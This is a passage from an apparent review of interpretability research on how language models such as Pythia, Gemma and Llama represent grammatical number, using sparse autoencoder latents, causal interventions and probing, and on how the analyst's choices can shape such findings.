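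Bondielli and colleagues did not intervene on their latents, and they note that a classifier's weights are not evidence of what the model uses. An intervention test would also be harder for nouns in general than for plurals. Many different words can follow a noun, so it is unclear which output should change when a noun latent is changed. The expected change is clearer for number because English grammar usually allows only one verb form.

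## Whether the model uses the feature: the case of grammatical number

Researchers report three kinds of causal finding about features for grammatical number. Setting a feature to a high value may make the model write "are" instead of "is". Removing the feature may make the model choose the wrong verb form. The feature's natural variation between ordinary sentences may also cause the model to write "are" in one and "is" in another. The model uses the feature for agreement only if this third finding holds, and the first two don't guarantee that it does.

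Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, give an example from outside grammar. Other researchers had found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active on names the model has no information about. When Che and Li pushed this latent far above its usual values, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about such names, compared with 33% without the change. They then changed the latent only at the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range made the model decline 1.5 percentage points more often, which is within the margin of error. Setting it far above that range added 12 points. Very large changes can affect later layers in ways that the latent's ordinary values never do.

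Removing a feature can understate or overstate its role. Suppose two features both encode number and either one is enough to produce "are". Removing one changes nothing, even though the model uses both. If the model needs both, removing one stops it from producing "are", but adding only one to a singular sentence has no effect. Che and Li found both patterns when they swapped values along a direction that separates known from unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined to answer. The reverse swap removed only 7% of that difference. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%.

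Removal often means setting an activation to zero. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) recommends copying a value from another input instead, because activations are rarely zero and setting one to zero can put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

### From noun to verb in Pythia-70M

Solinsky and Pakhomov traced number agreement through Pythia-70M by copying values in this way. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention and feed-forward component, on the embeddings, and on the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for the next token. They then collected pairs of prompts that differ only in the number of one noun:

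| Type of prompt | Example | The next verb must agree with |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The man/men in the park | man/men |
| After a relative clause | The man/men that the dog sees | man/men |
| Inside a relative clause | The man that the dog/dogs | dog/dogs |

A fourth set had longer relative clauses, with eleven tokens per prompt.

To find candidates, they measured how well each latent's values separate singular from plural prompts. Their measure, Cliff's delta, compares every plural value with every singular one:

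$$\delta = \text{share of comparisons where the plural value is higher} - \text{share where it is lower}$$

If a latent has the values 2, 5 and 6 on plural prompts and 1 and 3 on singular ones, the plural value is higher in five of the six comparisons and lower in one, so $\delta$ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept only latents above 0.7 or below −0.7, so they would narrowly exclude this one. They also used a quick estimate of each latent's effect on the verb to discard unpromising ones. This estimate was unreliable and, for prompts ending inside a relative clause, missed two plural-noun latents that had strong effects.

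The next step was to score the model's preference for singular or plural verbs. "Is" and "are" would not be enough, because a latent might favour "is" for some other reason, such as a role in forms like "is running". Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore used 367 pairs of verb forms. Leaving aside two penalties that matter for specificity, the score is

$$B = \sum_{v} w_v \ln\frac{P(v_{\text{sg}})}{P(v_{\text{pl}})}, \qquad w_v = \frac{-1}{\ln\big(P(v_{\text{sg}}) + P(v_{\text{pl}})\big)}$$

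where $P(v_{\text{sg}})$ and $P(v_{\text{pl}})$ are the probabilities of a verb's two forms. The weight $w_v$ reduces the influence of unlikely verbs, on which the model is often wrong. After "The dogs that the cat sees", for example, Pythia gives "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" only 0.00005. This pair has a weight of 0.11, while a pair with a total probability of 0.12 has a weight of 0.47.

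To measure a latent's effect, Solinsky and Pakhomov gave it the value from the other prompt in the pair and calculated what fraction of the way $B$ moved towards that prompt's score. Suppose $B$ is 2 for "The dog in the park" and −1 for "The dogs in the park", a difference of 3. If giving the plural prompt the latent's singular value raises $B$ by 1.5, from −1 to 0.5, the latent's strength towards singular is 1.5/3, or 0.5. A strength of 1 would mean the latent accounts for the whole difference.

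They used the same calculation to connect latents to one another. They name each latent by its layer (counted from zero), its component and its number, so 0:mlp:134 is latent 134 in the first feed-forward component. 0:mlp:134 is active on plural nouns. Another latent, 5:attn:966, appears at the last token of the prompt, where it promotes plural verbs. When they changed 0:mlp:134 on a plural subject to the value it has on a singular subject, 5:attn:966 moved 75% of the way to its own value in singular sentences.

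A plural noun affected the output most by suppressing a latent that promotes singular verbs such as "is", "includes" and "says". A separate latent promotes "are" and "have", along with the French "sont" and Portuguese "são", which both mean "they are".

Solinsky and Pakhomov also found an indirect route through the token right after the subject. There, 2:attn:1119 is active after singular nouns and inhibits 4:attn:429, which promotes plural verbs. A plural noun suppresses 2:attn:1119 and so removes this inhibition.

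This account doesn't explain how the last token locates the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for the answer in an attention head that carries more than half of the number signal to 5:attn:966. In the part of the head that determines which tokens it attends to, removing a single latent weakened the signal by more than half for 11.0% of latents, compared with 11.6% of random directions. The SAE latents were therefore no more useful than random directions for explaining this step.

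### A latent that works only when forced

One latent, 4:mlp:961, passed the commonly used tests. When Solinsky and Pakhomov forced it on at the last token of prompts like "The man that the dog sees", it strongly promoted plural verbs. This held across many sentences and verbs, so the latent could not have been specific to "are" or to one noun.

They then recorded its values without any intervention. In prompts with a relative clause, 4:mlp:961 follows the noun inside the clause, not the subject of the sentence:

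| Prompt | Number that 4:mlp:961 follows | Correct next verb |
|---|---|---|
| The man that the dog sees | singular ("dog") | is |
| The men that the dog sees | singular ("dog") | are |
| The man that the dogs see | plural ("dogs") | is |
| The men that the dogs see | plural ("dogs") | are |

In the second and third rows, a model that relied on this latent would choose the wrong verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that Pythia does not use it at all for agreement across these clauses. The effect of forcing the latent is still real, since later layers turn activity in this direction into plural verbs. Pythia may use the latent for the verb inside the clause, as in "the dogs see". Solinsky and Pakhomov found that agreement inside the clause relies partly on latents that come from the same component and play no part elsewhere.

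Copying natural values would have exposed the problem. "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees" have the same noun inside the clause, so 4:mlp:961 should have nearly the same value in both, and swapping the two values should hardly affect the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov recommend checking that a candidate's natural values fall into two separate ranges, one for cases where the feature should be on under the hypothesis and one for cases where it should be off.

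*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that latents that respond to a concept in the input are relatively ineffective for steering the output, even when they look relevant, and that latents with a direct effect on the output work much better. Either kind could be labeled "plural".

By contrast, the natural values of the latent 4:attn:429 help explain some of Pythia's mistakes. When the main subject is plural, the model copies this latent onto every token of the relative clause. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, but the latent is still mildly active because of "boys". When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed it from the last token, the model's preference for singular verbs increased. This is good evidence that the model uses the latent, because they removed a value that the model had produced itself, and its answer improved.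 General damage from the intervention would be unlikely to cause that improvement.

### Effect sizes in three models

Solinsky and Pakhomov repeated the search on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, but only in the embeddings. The quick estimate failed on these larger models, so they measured the effect of every latent, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama. The table lists the strongest latent in each model and two others from Pythia. Each cell gives the strength towards singular, then the strength towards plural.

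| Model and latent | Prepositional phrase | After a relative clause | Inside a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, we:97 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Pythia-70M, we:1173 (many objects) | 0.50 / 0.12 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.10 |
| Pythia-70M, we:108 (mostly people) | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.56 / 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2b, we:533 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
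| Llama-3.1-8b, we:440 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

These are large effects for single latents. In Pythia, both we:108, the latent for human plurals, and we:1173, which is most active on words like "balloons" and "tables", affect the verb, so the plural looks more like a group of overlapping latents than a single one. Gemma and Llama each have one dominant latent and only a few weaker ones. Their dictionaries were larger than Pythia's but had fewer latents for the plural, although larger dictionaries tend to split features.

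The strengths are not separate shares of a whole, which would add up to 1. For prompts that end after a relative clause, the strengths towards singular of Pythia's eight latents add up to 3.6. Solinsky and Pakhomov say that many of the latents they found are probably somewhat redundant, and suspect that their SAEs split some features that belong together.

Che and Li avoided this problem by changing a large set of latents together. They took 147 latents that Samuel Marks and colleagues had linked to agreement in a version of Pythia-70M, and tested them on 232 pairs of prompts built from nouns that hadn't been used to choose the latents. They wanted to explain the model's preference for singular verbs after "The nurse" and plural verbs after "The nurses". They also ran a "rescue" test, in which they changed latents in the embeddings to disrupt the model's choice of verb, restored the 147 latents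 later in the model, and measured how much of the disruption disappeared.

| How they changed the activation | Singular values in plural prompts | Plural values in singular prompts | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the change along each latent's direction | 94.6% | 95.1% | 87.7% |
| Adjusting it until the SAE reads the requested values | 79.9% | 98.1% | 56.0% |

The first row is strong evidence that Pythia uses these latents. They carry nearly all of the difference between singular and plural, and most of the effect of the embeddings passes through them. The second row shows that even a good result depends on how the researcher makes the change. The second method matches the requested latent values much more closely but reproduces the model's behaviour less well, because later layers take the activation itself as input, not the SAE's encoding of it.

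These experiments used constructed sentences. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, also tested natural sentences, and studied neurons instead of latents. In the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b, they narrowed the main route for agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, the head copies information from there to the last token, and the other eight neurons act at the last token. Swapping the activations of these components between "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" moved the model's verb preference 83% of the way to its preference for the other sentence. Replacing the activations with average values removed 78% of the preference for the correct verb.

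On 80 examples from Wikipedia, the figures were 82% and 73%. This result comes closest to showing that natural variation drives the verb in ordinary text, although Yao and colleagues still had to write the partner for each sentence. They also chose the components partly by hand, and the circuit failed when they added an adverb to the prompts.

### Whether singular is only the absence of plural

Almost all of the noun latents that Solinsky and Pakhomov found are high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. The exceptions in the embeddings were one latent in Llama and some in Pythia for long relative clauses. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that these models mainly mark plural and treat singular as the default.

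Linguists can describe a contrast like singular and plural in two ways. In a binary analysis, every noun is either plus plural or minus plural, and grammatical rules can refer to either value. In a privative analysis, "dogs" has a plural mark and "dog" has no number mark. Rules can refer only to the plural mark, and anything without it gets the default treatment. English verbs offer some support for the privative analysis. In "That the dogs barked is surprising", the subject is a whole clause, which is not obviously singular, but the verb is still "is". Solinsky and Pakhomov also cite the linguist Joseph Greenberg's generalisation that if a language suspends number agreement in certain word orders, it does so when the verb comes before the noun, and the verb is then singular.

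The first of two pieces of evidence from the models is that the SAEs contain few latents for singular nouns. An SAE can represent a binary contrast with a single latent, even though latents are generally not negative, because it also adds a fixed offset to every reconstruction. Suppose a model encodes singular as −1 and plural as 1 along some direction, and 70 of every 100 nouns are singular. With an offset of zero, the SAE needs an active latent on all 100 nouns, but with an offset of −1, it needs one only on the 30 plurals, with value 2. Training favours dictionaries that need fewer active latents, so an SAE could represent a perfectly binary contrast as the presence or absence of the rarer value.

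Removing a plural latent also usually changed the verb more than adding one. This was true of Pythia and mostly of Gemma, but not of Llama, whose strongest latent had a larger effect towards plural. The privative analysis doesn't predict this difference. If $B$ were a weighted sum of latent values, switching a latent between its singular and plural values would move $B$ equally far either way, whether the singular value was 0 or −1. The difference therefore means that the latents interact. Perhaps a later layer responds fully only when several plural latents are active together, so removing one has a much larger effect than adding one. This would fit the results for the 147 latents, since changes towards singular and towards plural were almost equally effective when Che and Li moved the whole set along the latents' directions.

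Yao and colleagues provide better evidence for the privative analysis. The ten neurons at the subject in Pythia-1b are highly active on plural nouns, but about as active on singular nouns as on words that aren't nouns. Non-nouns are the right comparison because in a privative system a singular noun should look like a word with no number. This evidence also doesn't depend on an SAE. But other neurons could still mark singular nouns, and Pythia-70M's indirect route does include a latent, 2:attn:1119, that is active after them. Yao and colleagues also found that the attention head carries number along a single dimension. This is compatible with both analyses, since a single dimension can represent the two numbers either as zero and one or as minus one and one.

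The asymmetry could also come from frequency. Early in training, the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues studied preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. A model that starts out this way only has to learn when to switch to a plural verb, and features for plural nouns would be enough for that. Solinsky and Pakhomov likewise suspect that the asymmetry comes from the text and not from the learner. They mention studies in which plural nouns produced more brain activity than singular ones, a difference that could have the same source. A frequency effect would explain why a model has a singular default, but it wouldn't show that the default is privative in the linguists' sense.

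A better test would use subjects that have no number, such as the clause "That the dogs barked". A privative model, which marks only plurals, should treat these clauses like singular nouns. If a model instead has a state that is active on "dog" but not on "dogs" or the clause, and changing that state can change the verb, the privative analysis is wrong for that model. For now, the evidence supports the weaker claim that these models mostly choose singular verbs unless something marks the subject as plural.

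### Grammatical latents beyond number

Number agreement may be an unusually favourable case. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, looked for latents in Llama-3.1-8B for 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each one they wrote 50 sentences that contain it and 50 minimally different ones that don't, such as "is eaten" and "eats" for the passive. They counted a latent as on if its activation was at or above its median, and calculated two probabilities:

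- The probability of sufficiency is how often the latent is on in the sentence with the phenomenon, among pairs where it is off in the other sentence.
- The probability of necessity is how often the latent is off in the sentence without the phenomenon, among pairs where it is on in the other sentence.

The harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity is the feature representation confidence, which averaged 0.75 for the latents chosen for English morphology and 0.82 for English syntax. Sufficiency and necessity here describe only how the latent responds to text, not how it affects the model's output, so they are evidence that the model encodes a phenomenon. Jing and colleagues chose the latents by their scores on these same sentences, so the averages are probably inflated.

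A second measure, feature intervention confidence, does concern the output. Jing and colleagues set a latent to 10 to enhance it and to zero to remove it, and GPT-4o judged whether the phenomenon became more or less prominent in the text. They compared the success rates with those for random latents from the same layer:

| Phenomenon | Enhanced | Enhanced, random latents | Removed | Removed, random latents | Intervention confidence |
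|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% | 8.3% |
| Linking verbs | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% | 22.9% |
| Politeness | 60% | 32% | 44% | 20% | 46.9% |

For past tense, enhancement gains 8 points out of a possible 96, and 4 of the 48 points for removal exceed what random latents achieved. Both ratios are 8.3%, so their harmonic mean is too. This seems too weak to support Jing and colleagues' claim that all the phenomena they tested show clear causal effects. With 50 trials, a difference of 4 points is two texts. The enhanced value was also far from natural, since the latents they chose for English morphology had an average maximum activation of only about 0.35 in the past-tense latent's layer.

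The model may use these latents even though removing them has weak effects. Jing and colleagues suggest that other latents compensate when one is missing. *Many Are My Names* (2026) makes the same point and adds that a model can recover the missing information from other tokens.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied removal in a simpler case, using latents that respond to one word and its variants. Here the correct label is hardly in doubt, and removing the latent should make that word less likely. It did so reliably in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, but most of the effects were small. Only 13% of the latents for ordinary nouns changed the word's score by more than 0.1 when removed, compared with 38% of those for function words such as "the".

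The result also depended on who had trained the SAE. After Cho and colleagues removed a word's latent in one family of SAEs, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Latents from two other families were harder to replace, and Cho and colleagues suspect this is because the SAEs were trained differently. A claim that the model needs a latent is therefore partly a claim about the SAE, even when the latent represents a single word.

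### Changing number and nothing else

A plural feature should change number without changing meaning, tense or the choice of words. A judge who looks only for more past tense, or a score based only on "is" and "are", can miss such side effects. In this invented example, two interventions on "The dog in the park" have the same effect on the ratio of singular to plural forms:

| | is | are | was | were |
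|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Intervention A | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Intervention B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Both interventions change the plural form from a tenth as likely as the singular to ten times as likely. A leaves the present tense three times as likely as the past, but B reverses that ratio. The combined probability of "is" and "are" is 0.33 both before the intervention and after A, but 0.11 after B.

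Solinsky and Pakhomov built this check into their score. One penalty lowers the score when the combined probability of a verb's two forms changes, and another lowers it when the probability of all other words changes. For example, adding the latent we:108 to "table" could make the noun more human as well as plural, so verbs such as "vote" and "argue" would become more likely along with "are". The combined probability of each verb's two forms would rise, and the penalty would lower the score.

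The penalties cover only the next word, so they are a limited test of meaning. A fuller test would let the model continue the sentence. If the change from "dog" to "dogs" is specific, "it" should become "they", but the text should still be about dogs in a park, at the same time and with the same events. A feature that implements number should also change pronouns and words like "these", so those changes are not side effects.

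### Whether grammatical tasks share circuits

If a model uses one internal state to represent number throughout the grammar, tasks that depend on number should use some of the same parts of the model. Hanna and colleagues compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task they found a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when the rest of the model receives activations from a contrasting input. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one.

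Their formal tasks included subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns, the choice between "ever" and "never", and the plurals of invented nouns such as "trult". The median overlap between formal tasks was 0.15, not much higher than the 0.11 between formal tasks and tasks such as recalling capital cities. Agreement, invented plurals and "ever" did form a cluster, but the choice between "ever" and "never" doesn't depend on number.

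Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for formal tasks recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on other formal tasks, somewhat more than on the rest. The difference was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or neurons. They conclude that no single region handles formal language tasks, but these tasks may share some mechanisms.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared 67 English phenomena in seven models and found a clearer pattern. They selected the units that responded most to each phenomenon. Agreement between subject and verb, between a determiner and its noun, and between a word like "herself" and its antecedent involved overlapping units. The selected units supported the models' grammatical performance. The pattern also appeared in Russian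 and Chinese. They conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for language models.

That category is broader than number. "Herself" also agrees in gender, and two kinds of agreement could share units that link words without sharing any that distinguish plural from singular. Low overlap is equally hard to interpret, because choosing "are" after "dogs" and choosing "trults" after "two" require different outputs, so most of their circuits could differ even if both read number from the same direction. A more direct test would copy the number state from "these" into a sentence about a dog and check whether the verb changes. Yao and colleagues copied activations between different sentence structures in a similar way, and the copied activations generally controlled the verb, but they tested only subject-verb agreement.

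In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks. Tasks from the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Disrupting the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on other domains. But three of the eight language tasks were versions of determiner-noun agreement, and another concerned word meaning. The results therefore show that large models have neurons specialised for language, but not that any of them represent number.

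The detailed evidence about number comes from models much smaller than the leading ones, which Solinsky and Pakhomov note are reported to have trillions of parameters. A model with one trillion would be about 14,000 times the size of Pythia-70M and 125 times the size of Llama-3.1-8b. The two larger models that Solinsky and Pakhomov tested had fewer and more dominant number latents than Pythia, which encourages them to hope that their method will work on still larger ones. But three models from different families are too few to establish a trend, and in the two larger ones they examined only the embeddings, not the route from noun to verb.

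## How the analyst's theory can shape the finding

An analyst who looks for grammatical number in a language model must decide which words count as plural, what kind of sparse autoencoder to train and how to label its latents. Any of these decisions can introduce grammatical categories into the result. A finding is a projection if its grammatical form comes from the analyst's choices and it would have appeared under a rival theory too.

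One analyst might train a classifier to find latents for "plural noun" while a colleague trains one for "word for several things". The two sets of labels differ on only a few words, such as "scissors", so both classifiers would probably do well on ordinary text. Each analyst could then report that the model has the category they started with.

A category that an analyst projects onto a model may still be real. The model might have a category of plural nouns, but the first analyst's result would be no reason to believe in that category rather than the colleague's. Every analyst has to make choices, so the useful check is whether the same procedure would have failed for someone with a different theory.

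### Annotation schemes

Researchers train probes on text that annotators have labeled according to a theory. For instance, a probe trained on Universal Dependencies labels is scored as correct when it labels "minutes" plural in "10 minutes is not enough time".

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained the same kind of probe on two annotation schemes for sentence structure. Universal Dependencies (UD) links nouns and verbs directly. A variant called Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives more prominence to function words such as "from" and "has". In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", UD connects "chased" to "room" and hangs "from" on "room". SUD connects "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room". The number of steps between two words in the tree therefore depends on the scheme:

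| Pair of words | Steps in UD | Steps in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| chased, room | 1 | 2 |
| chased, from | 2 | 1 |
| from, room | 1 | 1 |

The probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes distances between activations match these steps. For words $i$ and $j$ with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, the aim is

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d(i,j)$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of steps. A companion probe estimates how far each word is from the top of the tree, and the two together give a complete analysis of the sentence. Kulmizev and colleagues applied them to two older models, BERT and ELMo, in 13 languages.

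On average the probes recovered UD trees better than SUD trees, by up to 4 percentage points in BERT. The advantage was more than 10 points in some layers for Italian and Japanese, but Basque, Turkish and Finnish did not follow this pattern. SUD trees are usually taller, however, and UD's advantage tended to be larger in languages where the height difference was larger (a correlation of 0.82). *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that such probes do worse on deeply nested words. The apparent preference for UD may therefore come largely from the probe. Parsers trained directly on the two schemes did equally well, so SUD trees aren't harder to learn in general, but a simple probe could still have more trouble with them.

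For Russian, the probes attached 71% of words correctly under UD and 69% under SUD. A researcher who used only one scheme could have reported that BERT encodes that scheme's trees. The schemes treat "from" and "has" differently, so that part of the finding would be a projection of the chosen scheme onto BERT. The schemes agree on most other relations, so the evidence for those doesn't depend on which scheme is used.

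The choice of scheme can also change where a category seems to be in a model. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) studied semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In "John gave Mary a book", John is the agent and Mary the recipient. The study used English sentences that annotators had labelled under three schemes. PropBank has a few numbered roles (5 in the data), VerbNet has roles such as "agent" that apply across verbs (23 in the data), and FrameNet has roles for particular situations, such as "buyer" (189 in the data).

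The probes could draw on every layer of BERT and learned how much weight to give each. For verbs, the PropBank probe relied on the layers that also served a probe for sentence structure. The VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on layers that identify individual words. This makes sense because both schemes define roles for groups of verbs with related meanings. The German version of PropBank, whose annotations were converted from FrameNet ones, produced results like FrameNet's. The layer in which BERT appears to process semantic roles therefore depends partly on the annotation scheme.

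More recent work has the same limitation. *Derivational Probing* (2025) acknowledges that its method is tied to dependency grammar, in which trees contain only words, and may not carry over to theories with separate nodes for phrases. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 probing studies, found accuracy about 20 points higher for agreement and parts of speech than for the relations between verbs and their arguments. But high accuracy doesn't favour one grammar over another if both would label nearly all the words the same way.

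### What each kind of dictionary can find

SAEs don't need annotated text, but Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE design assumes something about how concepts are arranged among a model's activations, and tends to miss concepts arranged differently. In both ordinary ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which use a learned threshold, each latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary. Both designs suit concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. In a TopK SAE, only the few latents with the highest values stay active. This suits concepts that lie in different directions, provided that each takes up the same number of dimensions.

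Arabic has a dual, a noun form for exactly two things. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's activations are (−1, 1) for singular nouns, (0, 1) for duals and (1, 1) for plurals. Before the ReLU, a latent's value is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so its value for the dual is the average of its values for the singular and the plural. If that average is above zero, at least one of the other two values must be too, so no ReLU latent can be active on duals alone.

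A TopK SAE that keeps only the largest value can have a latent for each number. Here the three latents have directions (−0.71, 0.71), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the winning value in each row is in bold:

| Noun | First latent | Second latent | Third latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular (−1, 1) | **1.41** | 1 | 0 |
| dual (0, 1) | 0.71 | **1** | 0.71 |
| plural (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | **1.41** |

An analyst using the TopK SAE would report singular, dual and plural features, while one using the ReLU SAE might report features for "more than one" and "more than two". Some linguists treat the dual as a combination of simpler values, so the two analysts could claim that the same activations support different theories of grammatical number.

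TopK SAEs can miss concepts too, because they keep the same number of latents active on every token, while some concepts seem to need more dimensions than others. The days of the week, for example, can form a circle in two dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE that allows for both curved boundaries and concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and it found concepts that the standard designs had missed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes another option, treating concepts as points among the activations instead of directions.

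These assumptions mostly affect what an SAE can't find and how many latents it uses, so they cast more doubt on a claim that a model has no dual than on a claim that it has a plural. If a plural latent appeared in both a ReLU and a TopK dictionary, neither design's geometry would be likely to fully explain it. The rest of the training procedure matters too. Cho and colleagues found that the activation function alone could not explain why removing a word's latent had different effects in different families of SAEs.

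### Labels from examples and labels from weights

Analysts usually label a latent by reading text that activates it, and that text can mislead them. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". The sentences in one dataset that most strongly activated a unit in BERT could suggest a simple concept, while those in another dataset suggested a different one. An analyst who already expects grammatical categories will easily see one in a short list of examples.

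Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid examples altogether. They take a latent's direction $d$ and multiply it by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for each possible next token:

$$s = \mathrm{Norm}(d)\,W_U$$

Here $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The tokens with the highest scores in $s$ are the ones the latent promotes. For instance, one latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". A similar calculation with the encoder shows which input tokens activate a latent, and others show how the latent affects attention in the next layer.

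Liu and Deng counted a latent as having a clear meaning if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of the latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests. When they removed a latent that passed, the score of its top token nearly always changed more than when they removed a comparable latent that had failed. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with at most 0.13 for the latents that had failed.

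The removals are good evidence that these labels describe something the latents do. The figure of about a quarter is less informative, because it depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by hand, trying various values on different layers and then setting each cutoff at the median of a single layer. The spelling test would also count against some grammatical latents. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov describe a latent that promotes plural verbs in three languages ("are", "have", "sont" and "são"), but these words are spelled very differently.

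Some latents would also get a different label from their weights. A latent that is active on "dogs" and promotes "are" would be labeled "plural noun" based on its examples and "plural verb" based on its output. Both labels could be correct, since the first describes when the latent is active and the second describes its effect. Together they are a better guide to subject-verb agreement than either is alone, but they don't show whether the model relies on the latent in ordinary sentences.

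### Features in random networks

If interpretable latents come from what a model has learned, an SAE trained on a network with random weights should not produce them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights, then had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE. They scored the labels by whether a judge could use them to identify the tokens that activated each latent.

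In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, particularly for the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. The ordinary random networks kept one embedding for each token, so an SAE could still find a latent for the word "dogs", and "active on 'dogs'" is an easy label to get right.

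Commenters in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made the same point in defence of SAEs. They noted that all the sampled latents from random networks in the appendix responded to single tokens, and blamed the scoring method. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had also trained an SAE on a random one-layer model and found many single-token latents, but could make little sense of the others.

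Heap and colleagues' own data partly support this defence. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random networks they stayed limited to one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't show what SAEs have learned, not that SAEs learn nothing from training.

Patchworks, in which an analyst groups latents for individual words into one grammatical category, are a serious concern. An analyst could collect latents for "dogs", "children" and "tables" from a random network, and together they would cover plural nouns as well as a patchwork from a trained model. A single latent that responds to many unrelated plurals is harder to explain this way.

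Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one baseline they fixed the latents' directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. Their main comparisons gave these results:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Baseline |
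|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in from "France" to "Japan" while leaving its answer about the local language unchanged. A trained filter selects which latents to change, so it can combine many imperfect ones. The test of single latents has a different weakness, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

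However, "close to random" is less restrictive than it sounds. The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. A direction that moves as far as this rule allows can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction that was at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the "random" latents could learn a great deal.

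With directions that could not move at all, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and success at changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The baselines are therefore strong evidence against the usual scores but weaker evidence against the latents. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard set of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. When he repeated the others with new random seeds, the results varied more than researchers had assumed.

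Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though the reconstructions captured 71% of the variation. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the features. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is reassuring for grammatical number, since plural nouns are common in ordinary text, but SAEs may miss features for rare constructions.

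### Grammars with known answers

Nobody knows in advance which categories a large language model uses, so Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues trained small models on text generated by grammars they had written themselves (*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, 2024). One grammar produced simple English sentences, and another, called Expr, produced arithmetic in which each operator comes before the numbers it applies to. After training, more than 99% of the models' output followed the rules of these grammars.

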